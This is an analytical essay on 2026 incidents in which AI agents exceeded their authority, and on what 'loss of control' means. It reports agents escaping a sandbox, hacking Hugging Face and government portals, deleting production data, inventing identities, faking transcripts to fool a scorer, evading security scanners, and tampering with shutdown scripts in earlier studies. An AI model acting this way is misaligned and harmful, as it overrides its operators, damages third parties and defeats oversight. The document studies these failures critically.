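The company's handling of the breach attracted as much criticism as the breach did. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, during a review of past runs. It told the agency responsible, Services Australia, on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for security reports from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September.

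OpenAI apologised six days later, saying it had waited because it wanted to give a full account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner, as Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. Agents had also breached the sites of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. OpenAI did not consider the attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare serious enough to disclose, because it "seemed consistent with public access". That is hard to reconcile with Information Age's description of an agent trying to get non-public data. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again before a parliamentary committee, saying that models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes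 to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). At the same hearing, Anthropic said that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems.

The American cases that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September were much milder. Its agents had collected public information from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that they had used passwords or accessed anything private. On the same day, the research laboratory Transluce reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Transluce also found suspicious activity on other federal and state sites, but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI. A count of "government sites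 reached" therefore combines a real break-in with visits that any member of the public could have made.

### Agents in ordinary use

All of these agents were in training or under test, but a coding agent at the software company PocketOS was doing ordinary work when it deleted the company's production data, the live records that a business depends on. Written rules forbade the deletion, but the agent held a credential that allowed it to delete the data without hacking anything. The deletion took about nine seconds, too little time for anyone to read a log and step in. A credential with narrower permissions would have prevented the loss, as would requiring a person to approve deletions.

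The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, describes a smaller case from Australia in a notice of 11 August (ASD (2026)). A gym customer's own AI assistant changed the gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not reverse the removal.

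### The cases compared

| Case | What the agents were told | What access they had | What they did beyond the task | Who noticed, and when | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Get the flag using only the flaw named in the task | A sandbox with no direct internet connection, and a package store that could go online | Escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI staff saw early signs in May; Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
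| Anthropic | Get the flag; this is a simulation with no internet access | Open internet, by mistake | Broke into three real organisations | Anthropic, on 24 July, up to three months later | 30 July |
| AISI | Solve a hacking challenge; no rules about conduct online | Open internet, on purpose | Invented identities and tried to plant malicious code | AISI's security team, after about three days | By the end of August |
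| German wiki | Find information on the web within a time limit | Internet access meant only for reading | Wrote thousands of posts and saved them from deletion | A moderator, after nine days; outside researchers, in late August | 4 September, from the researchers |
| Medicare portal | Research medical spending | Live internet, with no login to the portal | Hacked the portal and read internal files | OpenAI, within eight weeks | 23 September, from the prime minister |
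| PocketOS | Written rules that forbade the deletion | A credential that allowed it | Deleted production data in about nine seconds | — | — |

### Barriers, rules and false descriptions

The agents in these cases crossed three kinds of limit. A barrier is a technical control meant to stop an action whatever the agent decides, while a written rule works only if the agent obeys it. In Anthropic's tests, the agents had neither a working barrier nor a rule about real companies, only a false description of their situation.

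The Hugging Face agents broke through a barrier that OpenAI had built, and they looked for flags in ways their written instructions excluded. The independent-agency reading explains this easily, because the agents kept working at the barrier for days and many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task. The operator-failure reading explains why they succeeded, but it explains less easily why so many of them tried. The wiki incident is a weaker case of the same kind, because the write restriction that the agents got past had a large gap in it.

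It also matters whose barrier an agent breaks. Anthropic's models and AISI's agents never had to escape from anything. Once an operator gives an agent open internet access, the only barriers left are those put up by strangers to protect themselves, who don't know that a test is running. In AISI's case, one of those barriers was a maintainer who happened to be careful.

PocketOS is the clearest example of an agent breaking a rule while using access it had. The operator-failure reading explains almost all of the damage, since the agent's credential let it do what the rule prohibited. Aviv Nahum of the security company Above Security told Smalley and Greig that nobody should rely on the thing they are trying to contain to contain itself. The agent's disobedience still needs an explanation, but a single deletion in nine seconds shows none of the persistence or ingenuity that the independent-agency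 reading requires.

A false description excuses an agent only while the agent believes it. In most of Anthropic's runs, the models had good reason to think they were attacking the target, so operator failure explains their behavior more naturally than independent agency does. The operator's mistake explains much less once an agent has recognized that the description is false. Of Anthropic's three models, Opus 4.7 continued after that point, Mythos 5 argued itself back into the false belief, and the prototype stopped. All three had received the same wrong information about the internet, which suggests that some of the difference lay in the models. Anthropic reasonably warns that the scenarios differed and that three incidents are not an experiment.

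AISI's figures allow a better comparison, because the models it tested faced the same challenge with the same open internet access. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models never did in their 44 runs. The set-up alone can't explain these differences. Mythos 5 may not have been more inclined to misbehave, since a weaker model might have had the same inclination but lacked the skill to build a false identity.

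The incident at AISI fits neither reading well. The agents bypassed no AISI barrier and broke none of its written rules, though they did break GitHub's rules. AISI had relied on the models' training to supply a rule it never wrote down. That was a misjudgement, and AISI treats it as one. But internet access explains only how the agent could reach the maintainer, not why it used a false name.

In three of these cases, at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, the agents had at least been asked to hack something, so their actions can be described as hacking the wrong target. That description does not fit the Medicare portal incident, in which OpenAI had asked for research on medical spending and the agent turned to hacking on its own when it could not get the data it was looking for. The operator-failure reading explains the open connection, the missing safeguards and the three months of silence, but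 not why an agent with a research question broke into a government server to answer it.

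## What "loss of control" means

As far as the public record shows, OpenAI could have shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face at any point, but in July it didn't know there was anything to shut down. Whether that was a loss of control depends on the definition. None of the 2026 incidents qualifies under the strictest official definition, though most do under the loosest.

### What the official definitions require

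The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, uses the strictest definition. Its 2026 edition, which came out before the summer's incidents, reserves the term for AI systems that have actively undermined human oversight and operate "outside of anyone's control", when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This excludes ordinary cases of AI doing something nobody wanted, as well as a gradual shift in which people leave so many decisions to AI that they no longer direct what happens. The Hugging Face break-in is far from meeting this definition, because the company shut the agents out about two days after they got in.

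The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments that developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign, defines the risk of loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss does not have to be permanent. The Code lists deception and resistance among the things the risk "may" come from, so the definition requires neither. Elsewhere, it lists the level of human oversight among the things that can give rise to a risk, so weak oversight is a possible cause of losing control, not the loss itself.

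This wording supports either answer to whether OpenAI lost control. If "ability" means what a company could do once it noticed a problem, OpenAI never lost the ability to shut its agents down. But "reliably" suggests that it did, because a company that finds out about a problem a week late can't reliably shut anything down.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, regulates developers of the most advanced models but does not define "loss of control." As enacted, it counts loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, which rules out the Hugging Face case. It separately counts cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to elicit it is exempt.

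The altered transcripts come closer to this second ground. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception, so the exemption probably wouldn't apply. However, the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and it is doubtful that a scorer counts as part of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

The newest official definition comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release for the panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in, defines control as lost when people can't "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI that acts on its own. This is close to the EU wording, but "constrain" makes it easier to apply to the break-in, since OpenAI's sandbox failed to constrain the agents.

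Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected many more definitions and found no consensus. A report from the research institute RAND centres its definition on a lapse in oversight, describing situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" an AI, with potentially catastrophic results. The definition in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is wider still. It lists several kinds of behaviour, including acting contrary to instructions and operating beyond the intended scope, and any one of them would apparently be enough. The invented £40 expense in the shop example might qualify, unless the bill's closing words, "so as to be harmful to humanity", apply to the whole list.

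| Definition | Must control be very hard or impossible to regain? | Must the system deceive or resist? | Is a lapse in oversight enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | Yes, it has to undermine oversight | No |
| EU Code | No | No, these are possible causes | Unclear |
| SB 53 | No, but someone has to die or be injured | No, deception is a separate ground | Not defined |
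| UN panel | No | No | Unclear |
| RAND | No | No | Yes, if the results could be catastrophic |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | No, resistance is one ground among several | No, the system has to misbehave |

Older industries don't offer a ready-made definition either. Stix and colleagues found that the term can mean a car swerving off its driver's intended path, a remote pilot being unable to command a drone, or someone misplacing a licensed radioactive source. The last is purely a lapse, and none of the three requires the car, drone or source to have goals.

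They propose three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. On this scale, the Hugging Face break-in is a deviation, while the botnet Amodei fears, which would do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, would be a bounded loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also grades the problem and predicts that it will emerge gradually. At its Level 5, corrective measures are ineffective. Grading is useful because officials may stop heeding the phrase "loss of control" if they hear it used for both a hacked server and human extinction.

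### The parts of control

Most of these definitions describe losing control without describing what having control involves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the field in general for this. It defines control very broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could lose control of their food supply through AI disruption without any AI gaining control of it. For the narrower case of an operator and an agent, the most useful part of the paper is the *control loop*. Whoever is in control must repeatedly sense what is going on, decide what to do and intervene, with enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.

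Applied to an agent, this means that an operator has control over a possible harm if they would notice it coming, could intervene, would choose to intervene, and would succeed. All four conditions must hold, so a kill switch doesn't give control to an operator who never looks at the screen, or who looks and decides to let the run continue.

Control is *lost* when all four parts were in place and one fails, for example because an agent disables the switch. It was *never established* if one of the parts was missing from the start. The UK's AI Security Institute had no system for watching its hacking test as it ran, so it never had control over its agents' conduct towards strangers. Control is *available but not used* when the operator knows what is happening and could act effectively, but doesn't. For example, on 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff had traced a network scan to the ExploitGym agents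 but advised that the run need not stop.

Chin and colleagues mention the objection that "loss of control" is the wrong term because people never had control of AI to lose. That may be true of a particular harm at a particular company, but it isn't reassuring, because an operator who never established control has usually made the mistake earlier, when it was easier to correct.

### Seeing and steering

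Noticing and intervening are separate abilities. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots, has distinguished them since about 1960, when Rudolf Kálmán defined each mathematically. A system is *observable* if someone can work out its complete internal state by watching its outputs for long enough. It is *controllable* if someone can bring it from any state to any other in a finite time by choosing its inputs.

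Take a car on a straight track. Its state consists of a position *p* and a speed *v*, and each second the driver gives it a push *u*, forwards or backwards:

new *p* = *p* + *v*

new *v* = *v* + *u*

The car is controllable because two pushes of the right size can bring it to any position and speed. Whether it is observable depends on the instruments. A driver who sees only the car's position can calculate its speed from successive readings, but one who sees only the speedometer can't work out the position, because two cars a mile apart at the same speed give identical readings. The driver with only a speedometer can still move the car anywhere, but doesn't know which pushes will get it to a chosen place.

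The fake transcripts in the Hugging Face case were an attack on observability in this sense. An agent ran one command and the transcript showed another, so two different actions left the same record. The fake transcripts did not affect OpenAI's ability to stop the runs. The comparison has limits, because Kálmán's definitions assume exact equations for the system, which nobody has for a language model.

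Monitoring matters even to an operator who relies on containment. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection has not kept up with what agents can do, and that people can't contain or control what they can't see. The claim about containment is slightly too strong, since a sound sandbox holds an agent whether or not anyone is watching. But the operator still has to check whether the sandbox is sound, and OpenAI's had a way out through the package store.

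### Reasons and responsible people

Control can mean something other than having an operator at a switch. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for *meaningful* human control over autonomous weapons and self-driving cars.

Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, a self-driving car that stops when a child runs onto the road is responding to its designers' reasons, even though nobody touches the brake. By contrast, a soldier who approves targets faster than anyone could examine them lacks meaningful control, despite operating the system.

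The *tracing* condition requires that, for any outcome, at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Most of the Hugging Face agents failed the tracking condition. Many of them wrote down the relevant reason, that the user had authorised only the target server, and then carried on anyway. A few responded to that reason and refused to take part, so the same set-up produced both kinds of behaviour.

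The tracing condition is harder to judge. People at OpenAI launched the runs and chose the settings, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board that other staff had already seen. Perhaps no single person both understood what the agents were doing and was responsible for the next run. If so, the condition failed even though the company as a whole had the information. That would hardly excuse the company, because part of its job is to get such information to the people in charge.

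### Control has to come in time

Noticing and stopping both take time. Chin and colleagues count too little reaction time as one way of lacking the capacity for control. With every clock starting when the dangerous behaviour starts, the condition is:

time to detect + time to respond < time to harm

In the Hugging Face case, a reasonable starting point is the founding of the main message board at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July. Agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers in the afternoon of 11 July. METR gives no exact hour, but if "afternoon" means noon to 18:00, the time to harm was between 61 and 67 hours. The message times are reconstructions and may be slightly off, but not by enough to matter on this scale.

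According to OpenAI's timeline, the alert that led to a shutdown came at 12:03 on 19 July, 253 hours after the board began. Responders started stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. The total of nearly 259 hours was roughly four times as long as the agents needed.

| Event (UTC) | Hours since the board began |
|---|---|
| Main message board begins, 8 July, about 23:00 | 0 |
| Agents run commands at Hugging Face, 11 July, afternoon | 61–67 |
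| Alert at OpenAI, 19 July, 12:03 | 253 |
| Responders begin stopping the runs, 19 July, 17:37 | nearly 259 |

Even this is too favorable to OpenAI. The alert concerned a different run, and the intruders had been gone for a week by the time responders found the connection to Hugging Face.

The speed of the response was not the main problem. An alert by about 06:30 on 11 July would have left the same five and a half hours to respond before noon. Preventing the theft of internal secrets early that morning would have required an alert by the evening of 10 July. Both estimates are a little generous because they count the runs as stopped when the effort to stop them began.

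The calculation changes if we start the clock on 27 June, when responders already knew about the agents' messaging, two weeks before the break-in. They had ample time to intervene but decided not to, which made their response time in effect infinite. Stopping the June run would not by itself have prevented the attack, which came from runs that OpenAI launched in July, but it would have made the message board harder to overlook when the company decided whether to launch them.

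Sometimes an AI system does harm faster than anyone can respond, as with the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, so any means of preventing or limiting the harm has to be in place beforehand.

### Four cases

Three hypothetical cases can be compared with that of the Hugging Face agents. In the first, a car's accelerator jams on a hill while the driver is reading a message, but the brakes work. In the second, a bank trader exceeds a limit day after day, and the risk department files the reports without acting on them. In the third, a zoo tiger walks out through a gate that a keeper forgot to latch.

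| Case | Would the operator notice in time? | Could the operator intervene? | Would the operator choose to? | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trader | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tiger | Yes | Yes, with a dart gun | Yes | Not reliably |
| Hugging Face agents | In June, yes; in July, no | Yes | In June, no | Probably |

Most people would say that the car was out of control, even though it has no aims. Under the EU wording, this is debatable until braking can no longer help, because the driver could stop the car but isn't doing so. The trader, by contrast, has independent aims and may be good at hiding losses, but the bank could end the trading with one phone call. Having independent aims is therefore different from being out of control. A definition like RAND's would still count the trader as a loss of control if the losses could be catastrophic, because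 oversight failed to constrain the trader.

The tiger's keepers have lost control by the EU and UN standards, because they can't reliably direct or stop it. If they recapture it by the evening, they haven't lost control by the *International AI Safety Report*'s standard. Whichever standard is used, it is true both that the tiger was loose and that it got out because the keeper left the gate open.

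The same holds for the agents, once we specify who lost control of what. Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to somebody and to a level, so losing it at a low level need not mean losing it at a higher one. OpenAI lost control of its package store in June and regained it by rebuilding the store in July. Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers until it shut the agents out. OpenAI could still stop the agents, but in July it lacked the information that would have given it a reason to. OpenAI's failures as an operator contributed to all of these problems.

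The UN panel and its critics disagree largely about emphasis. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treats the break-in primarily as a failure of model alignment and pushes corporate oversight and liability aside. In its press release, the panel does call overlooked cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", but it describes the worry that training leads agents to adopt goals of their own as "more insidious and grave".

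The panel's summary of its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, notes that no human directed the agents' individual steps, and that stopping these agents doesn't show people will keep control of more capable ones. Both points are fair, but people can leave an agent undirected even when they could direct it. The panel's definition covers only what humans *cannot* do, so it leaves out the staff who could have stopped the run on 27 June but advised against doing so.

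## Whether the agents acted on aims of their own

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the June run, but that doesn't explain why the agents behaved as they did. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold METR's findings in an essay as a history of three agent "civilizations", which revived an old debate about whether AI could be conscious, according to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth's answer that an agent merely carries out its code, "just as water finds its way down a slope". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, denies that the models have any autonomy or intent. These people are partly addressing different questions, because an agent can act "on its own" in at least four senses. The evidence for them is very uneven.

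### Four things an independent will could be

The weakest claim is that the behaviour was *unintended*, meaning that nobody ordered, designed or wanted it. A photocopier that jams meets this standard.

Calling behaviour *goal-directed* is a stronger claim. The psychologist William James illustrated the difference in 1890. Iron filings drawn to a magnet press against a card that blocks their way and stay there, whereas Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, looks for a way round it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later described a method for predicting things like Romeo, the *intentional stance*. The predictor assumes that a system has beliefs and desires, works out what it would be rational to do given those, and expects the system to do it. People play against chess programs this way. Hardly anyone could work out a program's next move from its code, but a decent player can try to predict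 it by asking what a strong opponent who wanted to win would do. Dennett held that a system really does have beliefs and desires if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and across many situations. Many philosophers find that too generous, but the predictions are enough for judging danger.

*Standing aims* are aims that a system already has when it starts a task and keeps when the task changes. The chess program has none. It plays to win the current game and does nothing to get more games or a faster processor.

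The strongest claim is that a system has a *full will*. In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined a will as the desire that actually moves someone to act. He thought animals have wills too, but that persons also care which desire moves them. A reluctant addict, for example, takes the drug but wishes the craving didn't move them to act. Frankfurt called someone who follows their strongest desire without caring which one it is a "wanton". A person's will is free when it is the will they want to have. Most people would probably add that a full will has to be conscious.

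| Claim | Everyday example | What would show it in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended | A jammed photocopier | Nobody asked for the behaviour or wanted it |
| Goal-directed | A chess program | It finds new routes when old ones close, in ways we can predict |
| Standing aims | A miser | It pursues the same end in unrelated tasks, even where this doesn't help |
| Full will | An addict who wants to stop | It cares which of its motives wins; for consciousness there is no agreed test |

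The warnings of 2026 could come true even if agents had far less than a full will. Merely goal-directed agents could create the internet-wide botnet Amodei warned of, if hijacking other people's machines helped them with some narrow task. Altman's fear that humanity could lose control of the future seems to require lasting aims as well, because agents that stop pursuing a goal when a test ends are unlikely to keep control of anything for long. Neither warning requires malice. The economist Christian Catalini told Axios that the agents had "no evil intent" and were solving the kind of problem their developers had drilled them on, but a system can fit that description and still be dangerous.

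### The argument, and whether to believe what the agents wrote

The case for independent agency in the Hugging Face attack goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody at OpenAI asked for the attack or wanted it.
2. The agents knew that it was outside their task.
3. They carried it out anyway, over several days, organising themselves, recruiting others and hiding some of what they did.
4. An agent that knowingly and persistently does what its operator doesn't want is acting on an aim of its own.
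5. It will bring that aim to other tasks.

Few people dispute that OpenAI didn't want the attack, but that only means the behaviour was unintended. It is harder to establish what the agents knew, because most of the evidence is their own written reasoning.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, gives two reasons to distrust models' written reasoning. Studies have found that models sometimes write plausible reasoning that has little to do with how they reached their answer. Models were also trained on many stories about AI running amok, and are more likely to write in that style when a prompt mentions that they are AI systems. Newport writes that presenting selected excerpts as the plotting of a malicious mind "borders on research malpractice".

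Both reasons are sound in general, and they justify caution about any single striking quotation. But in this case the agents' written reasoning fits some very odd behaviour. Within hours the agents could compute the correct flag for any exercise, and submitting it would have been enough to pass. They spent days on a harder problem because they believed, wrongly, that OpenAI would read their transcripts. One of Newport's readers, defending the intentional stance, pointed out that those days are difficult to explain without that false belief. The reasoning also fits the behaviour in a smaller case, in which an agent called 49903 invented a kind of trip-wire, a script that would report back on the scorer after the agent had finished and shut down. As its own submission approached, the agent put the benefit of the script's latest version at under 5% and the risk to its own task at perhaps 20%,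 and it deleted the script minutes before submitting.

Science fiction may have influenced some of the agents' vocabulary, such as "collective" and "sacrifice". It explains the content less well, because machines in those stories usually turn against humanity, while these agents wrote mostly about scorers, flags and how much budget they had left.

Newport also suggests that a long chain of prompts drifts from its purpose like a message in a game of telephone. But drift should scatter agents in different directions, and hundreds of these agents converged on the same few projects. Newport at first described the swarm as helpers launched by a few programs, but corrected this on 1 September because METR's report pointed to many hundreds of separately launched agents.

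The intentional stance therefore predicts the agents' behavior well, and Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, also defends human-like descriptions of agents because they predict better. Seth's water is closer to James's iron filings, because it doesn't climb out of a hollow to reach a lower valley on the other side. Several agents, however, gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something.

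### Recruiters and volunteers

The agent that coordinated much of the cheating research assigned some long-running agents as recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into running experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. One target, KAM1196A, promised to take down the program it was supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would load in its place, and then tried to put this off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A was already "poisoned" and had nothing to lose, while the result would save hundreds. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but then reasoned that going ahead would be fairer and decided to do it. METR could not confirm that it did.

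This incident is about as close as the published record comes to a conflict of will in Frankfurt's sense, but it isn't very close. KAM1196A weighed one motive against another, which Frankfurt's "wanton" could also do. A person, in his sense, also cares what kind of motive governs them, but the published excerpts show a calculation about what would help or harm the group. A model that has learned from human writing would produce sentences about its gut whether or not they described anything real in it. The incident gives no good reason to believe that the agent had a full will, though the transcripts couldn't rule one out.

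The agents' helpfulness to each other matters more for whether they had standing aims. METR roughly sorted the motives of 100 agents, each of which could have several. Besides motives involving the scorer and the solutions, it found a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials in 66 agents, opportunistic exploration in 44, and a wish to help peers or strengthen the collective in 21. This matches what the investigators saw elsewhere, where agents handed over their notes as their runs ended and METR noticed none that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. One agent observed that its task didn't instruct the agents to help each other. Helping the collective is the best candidate in the incident for an aim that went beyond the task, because nobody had set it as a goal.

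### The passing score

Most of the rest points back to the task. The 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, and the other 700 made up 7%. Per exercise, this gives a ratio of

(93 ÷ 198) / (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved exercise was therefore nearly fifty times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved at some point. Agents with a general taste for power or freedom should have been interested whether or not their own exercise was solvable. (Part of the gap may just reflect time, since an agent that solves its exercise has no reason to hang around.)

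The main coordinator's interest in Hugging Face was similarly narrow. It hoped the company's machines also hosted the programs in the exercises, which would have let agents replace them with easier ones. It seemed to lose interest when the agents it had assigned found no connection, although its transcript ends soon afterwards. An agent that wanted access for its own sake would still have valued those servers.

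The concealment had the same aim, since the agents were trying to fool the scorer. METR suspects that the agents left their chains of thought undisguised as a by-product of training. OpenAI tries not to train on what models write there, so the agents may have learned that their reasoning doesn't affect their score. The agents also evaded automated security checks, for example by disguising a stolen password after a scanner had rejected it, but usually only when a check blocked their next step. Some of this deception was skilful, but it is weak evidence that the agents wanted to escape human control.

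The two readings disagree about whether the agents acted on an aim of their own because they disagree about what the operator's aim was. OpenAI asked for flags that agents had obtained through a particular flaw. The agents aimed to get a scorer to record that they had done so. These aims lead to the same behaviour when an exercise is solvable, but to completely different behaviour when it is impossible. A post on Redwood Research's blog calls this pattern "score-seeking". A commenter on the post fairly objected that score-seeking is inferred from behaviour and that nobody has observed the motive directly. If the inference is right, the agents had an aim that OpenAI didn't want them to have, but they formed it from materials OpenAI supplied.

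### What training rewarded

OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring attempts, and an undetected cheat scores as well as an honest solution. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it exactly and was rewarded. In another, the agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a specific "updated" time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time, and was again rewarded.

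After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning that models had written during training and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing had increased over one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. Cheating had also increased over the runs that contributed to the incident, though most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Models probed most when a tool or internet connection they expected was missing or broken. OpenAI tries to repair faulty exercises but says it can't catch them all at the scale of its training. In effect, it repeatedly gave agents tasks in which their access was blocked and occasionally rewarded them for getting around the block.

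The company also trained its models to work together through an official tool for launching helpers and exchanging information. In rare cases, agents communicated through improvised channels when the tool was switched off, and training reinforced this too. OpenAI believes the habit spread from use of the official tool, where collaboration is rewarded. This explains the message board fairly well. It does not fully explain why agents gave up their own tasks for a stranger's, which remains the least understood part of their behaviour.

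OpenAI reasonably calls the attack by 700 agents "an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. But that description fits poorly with the tendency behind the attack, which was growing during ordinary training and had already appeared in work unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent completing a spreadsheet couldn't open some linked files and tried to break into the package store to get online. The agent that hacked the Medicare portal was researching medical spending. The reader on Redwood's blog adds that a model instructed to post its results only to Slack, an office chat service, spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them publicly on GitHub.

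In each of these cases the agent pursued whatever its task required, but the habit of treating barriers and instructions as obstacles carried over between tasks. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that training a model as an agent leads it to "want" things at several levels: success at the present task, the kinds of action that have brought success before, and abilities that make it more successful in general. The 66 agents with a broad interest in credentials fit the last of these. If Alexander is right, a habit is hard to distinguish from a standing aim, since a habit of acquiring useful things looks much like a desire for them.

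The best evidence against a fixed aim comes from a later OpenAI test. OpenAI gave models ExploitGym exercises with the standing instructions and surrounding software used in its products. In preliminary results, this could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If the models had an aim that ranked above all instructions, their behavior wouldn't change so easily. It is unclear how far the result applies to models under pressure from hundreds of peers.

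### Experiments on other models

Researchers were arguing about motives like these before the incidents. In 2025 Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, of the non-profit Palisade Research, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their computer. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Many reports described the tampering as a survival instinct.

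In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, attributed the interference to unclear instructions. The model had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which came first. When they stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering. Palisade's fuller paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), confirmed that clearer and stronger wording made a large difference, but found that some models still tampered after explicit instructions not to, up to 97% of the time in some conditions. Models were also more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important rules. This is hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding or as a steady wish to survive, which shouldn't depend on where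 the instruction appears.

Ambiguous instructions explain less of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did not expressly tell the agents that staying out of other companies' servers mattered more than passing, but it did tell them that any other route to the flag would fail, and many agents themselves noted that Hugging Face was out of scope.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) made a broader complaint about research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the developer's. They compared it with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Those researchers were attached to their animals, relied on anecdotes and had no clear theory of what would count as language. One team later studied recordings of its own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that he had largely been copying his teachers. The comparison still applies to anyone who quotes an agent's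 "gut". It applies less to the count of altered transcripts, or to the UK AI Security Institute's finding that models facing the same challenge went out of bounds at very different rates.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes an experiment to separate the motives. The researchers took versions of o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often. This is better evidence of a standing aim than anything in the Hugging Face transcripts, because the experiment separated what the grader rewarded from what everyone else wanted. However, the beliefs were artificial, and o3 is not the model that led the attack.

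*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for the trend. It models mathematically how traits spread during training and predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 training attempts. If the attempts are spread evenly over 10 kinds of exercise, a trick that works in only one kind gets 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it gets 10. The strategy of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it gets 10,000 chances either way. Developers vary their training to make models more generally capable, so on this account they may also be strengthening a general tendency to aim for what graders reward.

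### More than half way to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra wrote METR's report with two co-authors. In *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Patel headlines an interview with her view that the incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". Cotra went further at the end of August, writing that it felt more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

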